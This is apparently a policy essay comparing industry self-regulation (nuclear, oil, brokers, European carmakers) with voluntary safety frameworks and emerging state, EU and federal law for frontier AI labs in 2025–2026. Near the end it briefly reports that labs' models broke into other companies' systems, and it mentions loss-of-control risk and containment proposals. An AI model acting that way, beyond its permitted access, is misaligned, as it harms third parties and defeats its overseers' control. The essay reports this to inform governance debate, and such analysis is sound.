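By most measures the plants became much safer. Stoneturn Consultants found that the average radiation dose among exposed workers had fallen by more than 90% since Three Mile Island. Workers reported injuries and illnesses at a fifth to a quarter of the rate at fossil fuel plants. But it is impossible to tell from these figures how much of the improvement was due to INPO. Every operator joined, so there were no non-members to compare them with, and the government tightened its own rules after the same accident. Operators also lost money whenever a reactor stopped unexpectedly, which gave them a commercial reason to prevent many of the faults INPO looked for.

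INPO did not catch everything. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that acid had eaten through almost the full thickness of the reactor's steel lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure.

INPO keeps its ratings secret from the public, arguing that staff would otherwise be less frank with inspectors. It spent nine years defending this policy against a lawsuit by the consumer campaigner Ralph Nader, and had won by 1993. A 1985 review by industry leaders recommended naming the best and worst plants, the only one of its recommendations that the operators rejected. However, the regulator can read INPO's assessments, so the operators aren't the only judges of their own plants.

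### Oil companies and the American Petroleum Institute

In 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 people and caused a vast oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico. The commission that investigated it considered whether oil companies needed an industry safety body like the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Its co-chairman, William Reilly, told Claims Journal (2010) that any such body would supplement strong federal regulation.

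The offshore oil industry had voluntary standards, written by the American Petroleum Institute. But the institute was also the industry's chief lobbyist, and the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill concluded that this role had weakened the standards. One industry representative said they had come to express the "lowest common denominator", a level that almost any operator could easily reach. Government officials then copied many of them into federal regulations, so the regulations were weak too. The institute also spent years resisting a proposal to make every company show that it had a complete system for managing safety.

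The commission found that between 2004 and 2009, the death rate per hour worked offshore was more than four times as high in American waters as in European ones. Many of the same companies worked in both places, so differences between companies can't fully explain the gap. The commission attributed it to differences in culture and regulation. Britain, for example, had for almost two decades required companies to make a documented case that their rigs were safe.

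### Stockbrokers and FINRA

FINRA, whose power over American brokers comes from federal law, has the sanctions that Responsible Care lacked. In 2021 it fined the trading app Robinhood $57 million and ordered it to pay customers about $12.6 million, the largest penalty in FINRA's history.

The brokers' regulator has legal power, but it has not always been independent of the brokers. In the early 1990s FINRA's predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers, both ran the Nasdaq stock market and policed the dealers who traded on it. In 1994 two economists, William Christie and Paul Schultz, noticed that dealers in many leading shares rarely quoted prices in odd eighths of a dollar. This kept the gap between buying and selling prices at a quarter of a dollar or more, at investors' expense. The Securities and Exchange Commission, the government agency that oversaw the association,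 concluded in 1996 that dealers had too much influence over the association and that it had failed to police them. The association had to separate its regulatory work from its market and spend an extra $100 million on enforcement.

FINRA has also missed serious frauds. In 2009, a committee of its directors found that FINRA had received credible warnings about the financier Allen Stanford from at least five sources between 2003 and 2005. His scheme continued until 2009 and eventually cost investors billions of dollars.

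*The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru, 2019) used FINRA's public disciplinary records to study American financial advisers. About 7% had a record of misconduct. Roughly half of those caught lost their jobs, but 44% of these found another job in the industry within a year. Advisers with a record were five times as likely to commit misconduct as the average adviser. FINRA has therefore punished a great deal of misconduct without driving many of the people responsible out of the industry, even though it has more sanctions than any AI body is likely to have soon.

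### How voluntary rules can hold off a law

Companies that volunteer to restrain themselves may be trying to head off a law. The economist Thomas Lyon, with John Maxwell and Steven Hackett, offered this explanation in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (2000). Lyon later admitted, in *Green Firms Bearing Gifts*, that the sudden spread of voluntary environmental programmes looked "strange, if not downright suspicious".

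In their model, companies first decide how much to restrain themselves. Campaigners for the public then decide whether to organise, which takes time and money. If they organise, both sides lobby the government, which sets a binding standard. If they don't, the companies' voluntary rules stand. Companies can therefore avoid a law by doing just enough that a campaign is no longer worth the time and money.

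A simplified example with invented numbers shows how this works. Suppose a law would give the public safety worth 100, and campaigning for it costs 30. Each unit of safety costs the companies 0.6, whether it is voluntary or required by law. If a campaign is certain to succeed, companies must volunteer safety worth 70 to prevent it, because the law would then add only 30, the cost of the campaign. If the campaign has a 50% chance of success, volunteering 40 is enough, because the law would add 60, and half of 60 is 30.

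| Chance that a campaign succeeds | Voluntary safety that prevents it | Public's expected gain if companies volunteer nothing | Companies' cost if they volunteer | Companies' expected cost if they volunteer nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 70 | 70 | 42 | 60 |
| 50% | 40 | 20 | 24 | 30 |
| 30% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0, as no campaign is worth starting |

At 50%, both sides do better with voluntary rules because nobody has to pay for a political fight. The public gets 40 instead of an expected 20, and the companies pay 24 instead of an expected 30. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett worked out when this happens in their fuller model. But the companies offer less as the threat shrinks, and at 30% they need not offer anything. The economists found some support for this link in data on American toxic emissions. Companies cut their emissions more where the threat of regulation was greater, as measured by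 membership of conservation groups.

The bargain can leave the public worse off if the campaigners don't speak for everyone at risk. Suppose the law would also bring a benefit of 200 to people who take no part in the campaign, such as foreigners or future generations. If a campaign is certain to succeed, companies will still volunteer 70% of the safety that the law would require. Compared with the law, the campaigners break even and the companies save 18, but the outsiders lose 60. Catastrophic AI risks fit this case well because they threaten many people who have no political voice in the lab's home country.

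Campaigners may also accept voluntary rules that are worth less than they seem. If companies promise safety worth 70 and deliver 20, the public loses 50 by not campaigning. Companies could also keep their promise until the campaign disbands and then weaken it, as frontier labs have often weakened their frameworks. *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance* (2019) argues that voluntary rules can benefit society when they replace a law, but only if companies make a real effort, and the benefit may be smaller than the law's would have been.

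In *Private Politics and Public Regulation* (2017), Egorov and Harstad extended this reasoning to a model that runs over time and includes boycotts. They found that self-regulation saves the government administrative costs but delays regulation. When there is no active regulator, companies restrain themselves to avoid boycotts, which benefits activists and hurts the companies. When there is an active regulator, companies restrain themselves to avoid regulation, which benefits the companies and hurts activists.

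### Experiments on voters, activists and officials

These models assume that voluntary rules weaken the demand for a law. *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (Malhotra, Monin and Tomz, 2018) tested this assumption with experiments on voters, activists and government officials, all of whom can press for environmental laws. The experiments measured how each group responded to companies' voluntary environmental programmes. Audubon, a bird conservation organisation, helped the researchers reach the activists.

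Relatively modest programmes made all three groups less likely to seek stricter government rules. This is surprising for the activists and officials, who might be expected to know that companies use such programmes to avoid regulation. The effect was strongest when every company in the industry took part. If the same is true of AI, a pledge that Microsoft and Amazon declined to sign should prevent or delay less legislation than one that every company signed.

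The experiments measured what people said they wanted, and nobody has shown that the same programmes would change a vote in a legislature. Other evidence points the opposite way. *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance* reported two studies of practices such as cage-free egg production and sustainable forestry, in which news that companies had changed their practices could increase public support for a law requiring the change, though the effect depended on people's politics.

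Both results are plausible, because a company that changes its practices may persuade people that the problem is under control, or may show them that it is real and affordable to solve. The second reaction seems more likely when some companies visibly refuse to follow, since people can then see whom a law would affect. That would explain why Malhotra and colleagues found the strongest forestalling when the whole industry had joined, but neither group of researchers has tested this explanation on AI.

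### The European carmakers' promise

The European carmakers' agreement is an example of both effects. In 1995 the European Commission, which proposes EU laws, adopted a strategy to reduce carbon dioxide emissions from new cars to 120 grams per kilometre (g/km), ideally by 2005 and by 2010 at the latest. In 1998 the European carmakers' association promised an average of 140 g/km by 2008, and the Japanese and Korean associations promised the same for 2009. This target was roughly a quarter below the 1995 average of about 186 g/km. IEMA's *Carmakers under pressure to speed up CO2 cuts* (2005) reported that the companies made the promise to avoid EU legislation.

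The target was precise, and the Commission published a progress report every year. But each association had promised only that its members would meet the target on average. No company had its own target, so one that kept selling heavy, powerful cars could leave the others to make up the difference. There was also no fine for missing the target.

By 2003 average emissions had fallen by almost 12%, about half of the promised cut, with five years left. According to the European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 443/2009* (2009), the Commission concluded in February 2007 that the EU would not reach 120 g/km by 2012 without further measures. The average new car sold in 2008 emitted about 154 g/km, 14 g/km above the industry's target.

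The binding law followed in April 2009. It limited average CO2 emissions from new cars to 130 g/km, gave each manufacturer its own target and fined those that missed it. According to the International Energy Agency's *Regulation (EC) No 443/2009 on emission performance standards for new passenger cars*, the limit covered 65% of each manufacturer's new cars in 2012 and all of them from 2015. The average had already fallen to about 127 g/km by 2013, and to just under 120 by 2015.

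| | Average at start | Average at end | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly under the voluntary agreement, 1995–2008 | 186 g/km | 154 g/km | about 2.5 g/km |
| Mostly under the binding law, 2008–2015 | 154 g/km | just under 120 g/km | about 5 g/km |

Official emissions therefore fell about twice as fast once the law was in place or imminent. Carmakers had also begun to introduce fuel-saving technology in response to record oil prices and new taxes, as well as the coming law, according to *How Clean are Europe's Cars?* (2009), a report by the campaign group Transport & Environment. The official figures come from laboratory tests, which carmakers learned to exploit. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, estimated that cars emitted about 9% more on the road than in the laboratory in 2001, and about 42% more in 2015. The real improvement was therefore much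 smaller than the official one, and heavy fines for missing a target may have encouraged companies to improve their test results instead of reducing emissions on the road.

The agreement very probably delayed the law, because the Commission chose to rely on it and proposed binding limits only once it was clearly failing. The eventual law was also weaker than the Commission's original aim of 120 g/km. The length of the delay is harder to estimate, because countries with large car industries would have fought a law in 1998 too, and might have defeated it.

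But the promise also helped bring about the law. Transport & Environment wrote that by 2006 the carmakers were already clearly going to miss their target, and that this failure inspired the binding limits. The carmakers had agreed to a numerical target, a deadline and yearly public reports, so they could hardly deny their failure. A vaguer promise might have delayed the law for longer.

### Whether frontier AI meets the conditions for success

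King later concluded that effective programmes rely on pressure from campaigners or the threat of government regulation, and on clear and impartial checks of whether companies comply. The cases above support his conclusion, and suggest that programmes also work better when an industry has few companies and they share a reputation.

| | Responsible Care in the 1990s | INPO | FINRA | Carmakers' agreement |
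|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few companies | No | Yes, a few dozen | No, thousands | Yes |
| Shared reputation | Yes | Yes | In part | Little |
| Inspection | Self-assessment | By peers, with the regulator able to see results | By FINRA's own staff | Official emissions tests |
| Sanctions | Expulsion, never used | Peer pressure, dearer insurance, pressure to shut plants | Fines and expulsion, backed by law | None |
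| Government behind it | Environmental regulators, but with no role in enforcing the codes | Regulator able to close a plant | Agency able to overrule FINRA | Threat of a law, carried out after 11 years |

Frontier AI has so few companies that their chief executives can meet in one room, as six of them did at the White House. But nobody can open a nuclear plant without a licence, whereas a new AI developer needs only money, chips and skilled staff. Chinese developers would also remain outside any American body. Many nuclear operators sold electricity in separate regions and so had little to lose by sharing what they knew, while AI labs compete for the same customers everywhere.

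AI labs partly share a reputation. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) expects that an AI equivalent of Three Mile Island would damage the whole industry. Yet Anthropic recruits staff partly by presenting itself as more careful than its rivals, which would make less sense if the public saw all labs as the same. Responsible Care showed that a shared reputation does not guarantee good conduct. In *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, Lenox (2004) explained that the whole industry often suffers when self-regulation fails, so each company has a reason to support a code and leave the hard work to others.

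Embedded evaluators have begun inspecting two labs. Like INPO's inspectors, they have access to staff and confidential information. But no regulator can routinely read everything they find, and no common scale lets one lab's chief executive compare its safeguards with a rival's. Outsiders also have no equivalent of the emissions database used to expose Responsible Care. That database covered every large factory and used the same measure for all of them. A researcher who wanted to know whether signing the White House accord made labs safer would have no comparable figures for the companies that didn't sign.

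Sanctions are the condition that frontier AI is furthest from meeting. The accord has none, and the proposed AI standards body does not yet exist. Insurance might supply some sanctions, as it did for nuclear operators. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, proposes that the government require major developers to insure against catastrophes, ideally through one specialised insurer they own jointly. The insurer would have to pay for a disaster, so it would have good reason to inspect its members and charge careless ones more. Insurance can also make companies less careful, because somebody else pays for their mistakes. Trout expects a net benefit only if the insurer's checks outweigh this effect. He doubts such an insurer will appear unless the law requires it.

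The threat of law is real in California and New York, which have already acted, but weaker at the federal level. The European Commission could hold carmakers to their promise because it specified an emissions level and a date. The White House accord now has dates, but it has no common measure of safety that people could use to tell whether a signatory had fallen short.

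## How governments respond to voluntary rules

Governments have responded to the labs' voluntary rules in different ways. California, New York and the European Union have written parts of them into law. The Trump administration prefers voluntary cooperation to legislation, but in 2026 it also took action against Anthropic twice, first over who could use its models and then over what the armed forces could do with them. Members of Congress have proposed laws that would give the government the final decision on whether a lab may release a dangerous model.

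### California's SB 53

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) is the clearest American case of writing an existing voluntary practice into law. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to National Law Review's *California Enacts SB 53* (2025). It applies to companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and its main duties fall on those that also have more than $500 million in yearly revenue.

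These large developers must write, follow and publish a safety framework, according to the bill's digest on CalMatters. The framework must explain how the company judges whether a model could cause a catastrophe, reduces that risk, protects its model weights, and handles dangers from models it uses only internally. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had frameworks covering much of this. The law lets each company choose its own thresholds and safeguards.

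SB 53 also makes it harder to change a promise quietly. According to PolicyRisk, a website that summarises legislation, a large developer must review its framework every year and publish any material change within 30 days, with a short reason. Zhu had found that companies left most material changes out of their own accounts of revisions, and this duty addresses that weakness. Developers must also report serious safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days.

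Penalties depend on severity and can reach $1 million per violation. An analysis by the California Legislature confirms that a company can be penalized for failing to follow its own framework. At its sales rate in the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic took in $1 million about every eight minutes.

California legislators weakened the state's AI safety bill before passing it. Their concessions included lowering the maximum penalty, which had been $10 million, according to a later analysis by the Legislature. They also let companies keep risk assessments of internal models out of public view and send the state confidential summaries instead. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine state, international and company frameworks by the Washington think tank CSIS, adds that in July 2025 legislators inserted a requirement that developers hire an outside evaluator, then removed it. Developers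 now only have to disclose whether they used one. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reported that lobbying by the technology industry had weakened the bill.

Only the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, can seek these penalties. He opened a formal investigation of OpenAI's Hugging Face incident in August 2026 and subpoenaed the company at the end of September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). The department said it was also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with California law.

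California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in mid-November. The California Department of Justice's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) alleges that the company misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit* (2026) reports that Bonta accuses the company of making deceptive safety claims. Public nuisance is an old legal doctrine against conduct that harms a whole community. If the claim succeeds, a lab could be liable for carelessness that its own framework never mentioned. No court appears to have imposed a penalty under SB 53 by early December.

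### New York's RAISE Act and the European code

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December. The June version would have banned companies from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Hochul negotiated amendments that removed this ban and brought the law close to SB 53. CSIS notes that legislators also dropped a requirement that companies commission outside evaluations, after fierce opposition.

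The European Union first passed a binding law, the AI Act, and then added a voluntary code to help companies comply with it. The European Commission published this code of practice for general-purpose AI models in July 2025. Companies that sign and follow the code can use it to show that they comply with the act, while those that refuse to sign must still comply and show it in some other way.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code |
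|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 |
| Training threshold | 10²⁶ calculations | 10²⁶ calculations | 10²⁵ calculations for the strictest duties |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Outside evaluation | Company discloses whether it used any | Company discloses whether it used any | Normally expected of signatories with the riskiest models |
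| Incident reports | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Within 72 hours | Within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity |

The European fine is the only one large enough to matter much to a leading lab. A company with Anthropic's recent sales would have a yearly turnover of about $67 billion, so the maximum fine of 3% would be about $2 billion. In the earlier example, a lab gained about $1.7 billion by breaking a promise. The maximum fine would deter that breach only if the lab thought its chance of being caught and fined in full was more than about five in six. The Commission has had this power for only four months and does not seem to have used it against a frontier lab yet.

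Most leading Western labs signed the whole code in 2025, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, leaving out those on transparency and copyright. Meta refused to sign, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the act. No major Chinese developer was among the original signatories.

The safety chapter follows the labs' frameworks by having each signatory set risk levels and tie safeguards to them. The code may also have influenced the labs' frameworks. It requires every signatory with the most advanced models to assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyber offence, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own framework two months after the code appeared, and OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026 uses the same four categories.

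### Why an enforceable promise may be a weaker one

A law that punishes companies for breaking their own frameworks gives them a reason to promise less in them. When a policy is voluntary, a precise promise might impress recruits, and a lab that breaks it risks little more than embarrassment. Under SB 53, breaking any promise in the framework could be a violation, so vague promises are safer for the lab.

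The best evidence for this effect is Anthropic's separate Frontier Compliance Framework. Anthropic published it just before SB 53 took effect, although the company had endorsed the bill. Gallagher calls the framework significantly thinner than the Responsible Scaling Policy because it defines tiers of risk without attaching binding safeguards to them. Gallagher thinks an auditor would probably find that Anthropic had followed it, because it is so easy to follow.

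Anthropic could have more innocent reasons to keep two documents. It revises its voluntary policy every few months, and using that policy for legal compliance would give each revision legal consequences. The fine is too small to explain much by itself, although an official finding of a breach would help investors and customers who wanted to sue. Legal exposure under SB 53 is also a poor explanation for Anthropic's largest retreat, dropping its duty to pause, because that duty was in the voluntary policy, which nobody could enforce under that law. The compliance framework shows that Anthropic kept its stricter promises out of the legally binding document, but not that the law weakened its actual safeguards.

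OpenAI's dispute with the Midas Project over missing risk tiers gives other companies' lawyers another reason to be cautious about making specific promises. If OpenAI's framework had promised no tiers, the group would have had nothing to compare with the company's conduct.

SB 53 covers some statements outside the compliance documents. It prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. A lab could therefore break the law by lying about its tests in a voluntary risk report, but not by abandoning its voluntary policy.

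Anthropic also asked legislators to require less than it had promised to do itself. CSIS found it surprising that the Frontier Model Transparency Framework, which Anthropic proposed in 2025 as a basis for legislation, contained no security measures. Anthropic's own policy had included detailed ones since 2023. The company may have wanted a minimum that many developers could meet, but a legislator who relied on its proposal would have written a weaker rule than Anthropic's own.

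### Voluntary cooperation instead of law

The Trump administration has mostly preferred to work with the labs by agreement, and it has also tried to remove the state laws that make their frameworks enforceable. In December 2025 Trump signed an order that created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and outlined limits on federal funds for states with "onerous" ones. Gallagher notes that in its March 2026 legislative recommendations, the administration asked Congress to override state AI laws but proposed no federal requirement for safety frameworks. Had Congress agreed, American labs' frameworks would have become voluntary again.

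Some labs hoped that voluntary cooperation would count as compliance with state law. In August 2025 OpenAI asked Governor Newsom to treat a developer as complying with California's requirements if it had signed the EU code or made a safety agreement with a federal agency. SB 53, which Newsom signed the following month, did not include that general exemption.

The administration became more interested in safety after April 2026, when Anthropic gave a restricted group of users access to its model Mythos. The model could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities by itself. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) describes a remarkable shift among officials who had spent months dismissing the national security risks of AI. Kevin Hassett, a senior White House economic adviser, spoke of a process that would allow future models to be released only after being "proven" safe.

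Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed in June, asked for less than that. It told a group led by the National Security Agency to design a framework under which developers would give the government access to new models for up to 30 days before release (De Mooy 2026, *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*). The order disclaimed any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that tests AI models, already had testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, and it added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

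The framework was due in early August, but the White House decided to keep it secret. De Mooy accepts that some tests should be classified, since they concern dangerous abilities. But she points out that export rules for computing hardware have long combined public thresholds with secret assessment methods, so companies know when the rules apply to them. Under the secret framework, a developer cannot tell in advance whether the government will want to review its model, how long the review might actually last or how to appeal. About 100 organisations had received early access to restricted models, and nobody had published the criteria for choosing those organisations.

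Secrecy also removes some of the benefits of voluntary rules. Rivals can copy a published safeguard, and campaigners can point out when a company ignores it, but both are hard to do when the framework is secret. The companies' own frameworks are easier to scrutinise than the government's. Soon after Trump signed the order, the administration reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models.

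Whether the arrangement was really voluntary is also doubtful. OpenAI limited access to GPT-5.6 for two weeks that summer before releasing it more widely. De Mooy thought labs were probably cooperating because they had just seen what the government could do to Anthropic and expected resistance to hurt them more.

### The export-control order of June 2026

On 12 June 2026 the federal government issued an export-control directive that blocked non-US citizens' access to Anthropic's two most advanced models, Mythos and Fable. De Mooy calls the result a nineteen-day shutdown, which ended on 1 July. American export rules can treat giving technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export. An AI company usually knows little about its users' citizenship, which may be why an order aimed at foreigners cut off Americans too.

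Universities, banks and health systems that had built services on the models found that the government could cut off an important supplier without warning. De Mooy writes that the decision had no published criteria and that there was no defined way to get the models back.

The order showed that the government could stop a model faster than any framework or board had done. But it gave labs little reason to keep their safety promises. A penalty encourages companies to behave well only if doing so lets them avoid it, and nobody outside the process could say what Anthropic should have done differently. Anthropic had voluntarily restricted access to Mythos in April. A rival could reasonably conclude that a good relationship with officials offered better protection than a strict framework.

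### The dispute over military use

Anthropic's other conflict with the government was over usage terms that the Department of Defense found too strict. In July 2025 the department awarded Anthropic a contract worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms barred the department from using its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that choose and attack targets without human involvement. The department wanted to be free to use the models for any lawful purpose, and in February 2026 it gave Anthropic a deadline to agree.

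Anthropic refused, and on 27 February Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said he would designate the company a supply-chain risk. That label is meant to protect the armed forces from suppliers that an adversary might use for sabotage or spying, and it restricts how defence contractors may use the company's products. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department. It accepted use for lawful purposes but said its contract also ruled out mass domestic surveillance and kept humans responsible for the use of force.

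The department's best argument was that Congress, the courts and elected leaders decide what the American armed forces may do, so a supplier that adds its own restrictions is making military policy without having been elected. A commander also needs to know that a tool will not become unavailable because a company disapproves of a mission.

In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei argued that existing law was not enough. An AI system could infer intimate details of every citizen's life by analysing widely available information on a vast scale, something the people who wrote civil liberties law never had in mind. A fully automated army of drones might carry out unlawful orders that trained soldiers would refuse. He asked for rules that would give courts and legislators, as well as commanders, oversight of such weapons. On this view, a company's restriction is a temporary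 substitute for legislation.

Anthropic sued in March. A federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures later that month, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a designation made under a separate law.

The government had the right to buy from someone else. Designating Anthropic a security risk went much further, because it threatened the company's business with other customers. In the two-lab game, a strict lab loses sales to a laxer rival, and here the government added a penalty. Labs will find it harder to restrict how powerful customers use their models if one of those customers can punish them for it. Anthropic kept its restrictions anyway, which makes this one of the few cases of a lab keeping a voluntary rule at a large and visible cost.

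### Three bills in Congress

The most serious federal bills began with a discussion draft by the representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. Their Great American AI Act would have stopped states from regulating AI model development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that it also included a voluntary federal testing programme. Groups representing industry, civil society and labour opposed the draft, as Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reported. Bullock called it the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety, but thought it would do more harm than good as written because it overrode so many state laws.

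Obernolte and Trahan turned the draft into the FRONTIER Act, which had three Republican and three Democratic sponsors in July (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). That version would have built on the labs' voluntary practice by requiring large developers to publish a safety framework, as SB 53 does (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Section-by-Section Summary*, 2026). But a new official in the Commerce Department would set minimum requirements for the framework's contents, so a company could no longer satisfy the law with one that promised almost nothing.

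The largest developers, those with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years, would also have to hire a government-licensed verification organisation to judge whether their safeguards were good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. Anthropic already weighs benefits against risks in its own Risk Reports, but under the bill the outside organisation would have access to unredacted records and make its own judgement. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to alert the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours.

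The Secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use for 45 days on a preliminary finding, or for a renewable 90 days on a full finding. A company could demand a hearing at which the government would have to justify the order. No other federal official could restrict a model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. If the government had based its June order against Anthropic on those grounds, it would have had to give reasons and state the conditions for lifting the order.

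The penalties were also much larger than California's. A company that broke its framework could owe up to $1 million per violation per day, so a single violation lasting 90 days could cost $90 million. Defying an emergency order for a month could cost $300 million, and wilful defiance would be a crime.

The summer's accidents changed what legislators wanted. In August, after the Hugging Face incident, Suhas Subramanyam, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, pushed for new language on containing AI models (Kelley 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*). By December Trahan had revised the bill, and two stronger proposals had joined it. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford 2026) compares the three as they stood on 4 December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger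 state laws.

| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsor | Lori Trahan | Senator Adam Schiff | Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
| Who tests models | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Before release | No binding federal safety standards | Government must approve the model | Model must meet government standards |
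| Main addition to voluntary practice | A government power to block a model | A licensing system | Liability for models' unintended actions, and possible limits on the pace of development |

Schiff's bill shows how quickly a legislator can take up a voluntary practice. Amodei proposed embedded evaluators on 12 September. The next day, Schiff called independent monitors inside AI companies one of the most promising suggestions and said a law should require every company to have them (*With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, 2026). He introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service.

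The SAFE AI Act is closer to the idea of embedded evaluators, but the evaluators would work for the government, which answers the objection that Anthropic can end METR's role whenever it likes. The bill would also let CAISI require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow and to keep people meaningfully involved in AI research. Hashim and colleagues read this as a power to ban fully automated AI research. Anthropic's 14-day wait before using a new model in such research is a small, voluntary version of this kind of limit.

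### Where the labs stand

No frontier lab appears to have clearly endorsed or opposed any of the three bills in its December form. *What They're Saying*, a collection of praise for the July version from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, quoted think tanks, campaign groups and non-profits that work on verification, but no frontier lab. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI have called for standards that would keep people in control of the future, but this does not commit them to any of the bills.

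Anthropic has said more than the others about the law it wants, and its position has shifted. It supported SB 53, RAISE and Illinois's SB 315, which Amodei described in June as the right approach while the risks were still unclear. He then asked for binding rules like those of the Federal Aviation Administration, which can ground unsafe aircraft. Under his proposal, qualified outsiders would test powerful models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could worsen the other three. The government could block a model that failed.

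A draft bill that Anthropic was circulating to legislators leaked in October, and it was considerably weaker than this. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, pointed out that evaluators could certify themselves. To stop a dangerous model, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, which would give no special weight to the department's judgement or the evaluators'. The draft required the court to consider how blocking the model might harm the company, its users and the public, but did not mention the harm of leaving it available. The bill would also have overridden state laws such as SB 53 without letting the department set stronger standards later.

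Hashim thought Anthropic wrote the draft to protect itself after an unpredictable administration had targeted it. The nineteen-day shutdown makes that motive understandable, and Amodei had already asked in June for protection against political favouritism. But a court hearing that protected Anthropic from an arbitrary order would also protect a careless rival from a justified one. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, later said that the language on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it.

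In his essay of 30 November, Amodei went further than the leaked draft and proposed a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on self-improving AI, and a slower pace at the frontier. He presented Anthropic's own delays and evaluators as first steps towards following that law voluntarily. This makes the voluntary measures a trial of the proposed rules, though legislators will learn little about a 90-day wait from a 14-day one.

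### Whether voluntary rules led to the laws or limited them

The state laws take their basic form from the labs' own practices. CSIS found that stricter state bills had failed, while more modest ones that mirrored industry practice had become law. The best-known failure was California's SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in September 2024. It would have required developers to be able to shut down their models completely, and none of the later state bills that CSIS compared included that requirement. After the veto, California's legislators settled for requiring what the leading labs were already doing.

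| Practice | Voluntary version | SB 53 and RAISE | Federal bills, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety framework | From 2023 | Required | Required |
| Outside checks | Partial, from 2023 | Disclosure only | Independent or government testers |
| Not releasing a model that is too dangerous | Promised from 2023, later weakened | Not required | Government can block the model |
| Embedded evaluators | Anthropic from October 2026, OpenAI from November | Not required | Government evaluators in the SAFE AI Act |
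| Limits on pace | Anthropic's delay and 14-day wait | Not required | Possible under the SAFE AI Act |

California and New York made the labs' easiest practice compulsory but left out the promise to hold back a dangerous model. Voluntary rules alone did not set this apparent limit. The labs had been promising since 2023 not to release unacceptably dangerous models, so legislators who simply copied them could have included that promise. Lobbying, the veto of SB 1047 and federal hostility to state laws better explain the omission. The voluntary frameworks mattered because they gave legislators requirements that companies had already shown they could meet and would find awkward to oppose.

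Illinois has since gone a little further. CSIS reports that SB 315 makes outside evaluation compulsory, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists it among the three enacted state frontier laws. Anthropic supported the bill. A state can therefore keep California's basic model and still go beyond its compromise.

Accidents have shaped the federal bills more than the labs' promises have. Trahan and Obernolte's June draft would have overridden state laws, but six months later none of the three leading bills would override stronger state laws. In between, labs' models broke into other companies' systems, and employees publicly warned of disaster. In a letter to Senate leaders published by ARI (2026), a coalition of campaign groups welcomed the labs' voluntary steps towards openness in September but said these would continue to fall short without binding standards.

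The White House accord has not ended calls in Congress for AI legislation either. Seven weeks after six companies signed it, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) quoted Jacobs as saying that "No industry gets to police itself". The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act had come to see self-policing as a reason to legislate. Theories of forestalling predict that a pledge will reduce demand for a law, and the accord may still do so among legislators who were already reluctant.

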